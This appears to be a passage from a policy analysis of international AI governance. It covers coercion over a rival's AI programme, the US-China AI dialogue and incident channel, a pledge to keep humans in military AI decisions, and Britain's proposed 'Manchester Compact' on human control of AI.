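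A's statements at the time of the attack also matter. Pauly's work on coercion suggests that B will concede only if it expects conceding to make it safer. A could announce the limit it wanted, accept the same limit and promise to stop attacking as soon as B agreed to talks. If A said that B must never have advanced AI, or that B's government must be removed, B would have nothing to gain from accepting a limit.

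The Iranian case is some evidence for both sides. Iran signed a memorandum with the United States less than four months after the second attack, so the attacks did not prevent talks and may have hastened them. But nuclear talks had also been under way before each attack, and Iran afterwards demanded terms that gave it more protection. B would have more bargaining power than Iran did. It would probably ask for more than it would have accepted before the strike, and the extra protections would make the cap riskier for A.

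### AI diplomacy in December 2026

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

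China began these talks while the United States was again at war with Iran. If Fu Cong's claim about American credibility in "any international negotiations" meant that nobody would negotiate with the United States, the talks count against it. But a dialogue and a telephone line require very little trust.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, a week after Bessent's speech, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Those details would matter after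 an unexplained fire like the one in B's data centre. A prompt denial from A would prove little on its own, but engineers who already knew each other could compare evidence before either government committed itself to an explanation.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and described this as separate from their competition (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Outsiders would find this promise almost impossible to check, since a government could let software make the decision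 and have an officer approve it.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. These restrictions already slow a rival's AI programme without force. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. MIRI asks why states have not also begun sabotage, and thinks researchers should work out what would make them start.

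Britain wants a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to reach a "Manchester Compact". It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has put this agreement ahead of its own AI law.

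Independent checks may be of limited use for now. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can certify that a model is safe, which is an argument for a cap on computing power. The measures reported for the compact do not include such a cap or a promise not to attack data centres.

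Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Trump's opposition to global rules makes American support doubtful. His stated reason for resisting guardrails was the American lead in AI, not fear that China would break an agreement. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
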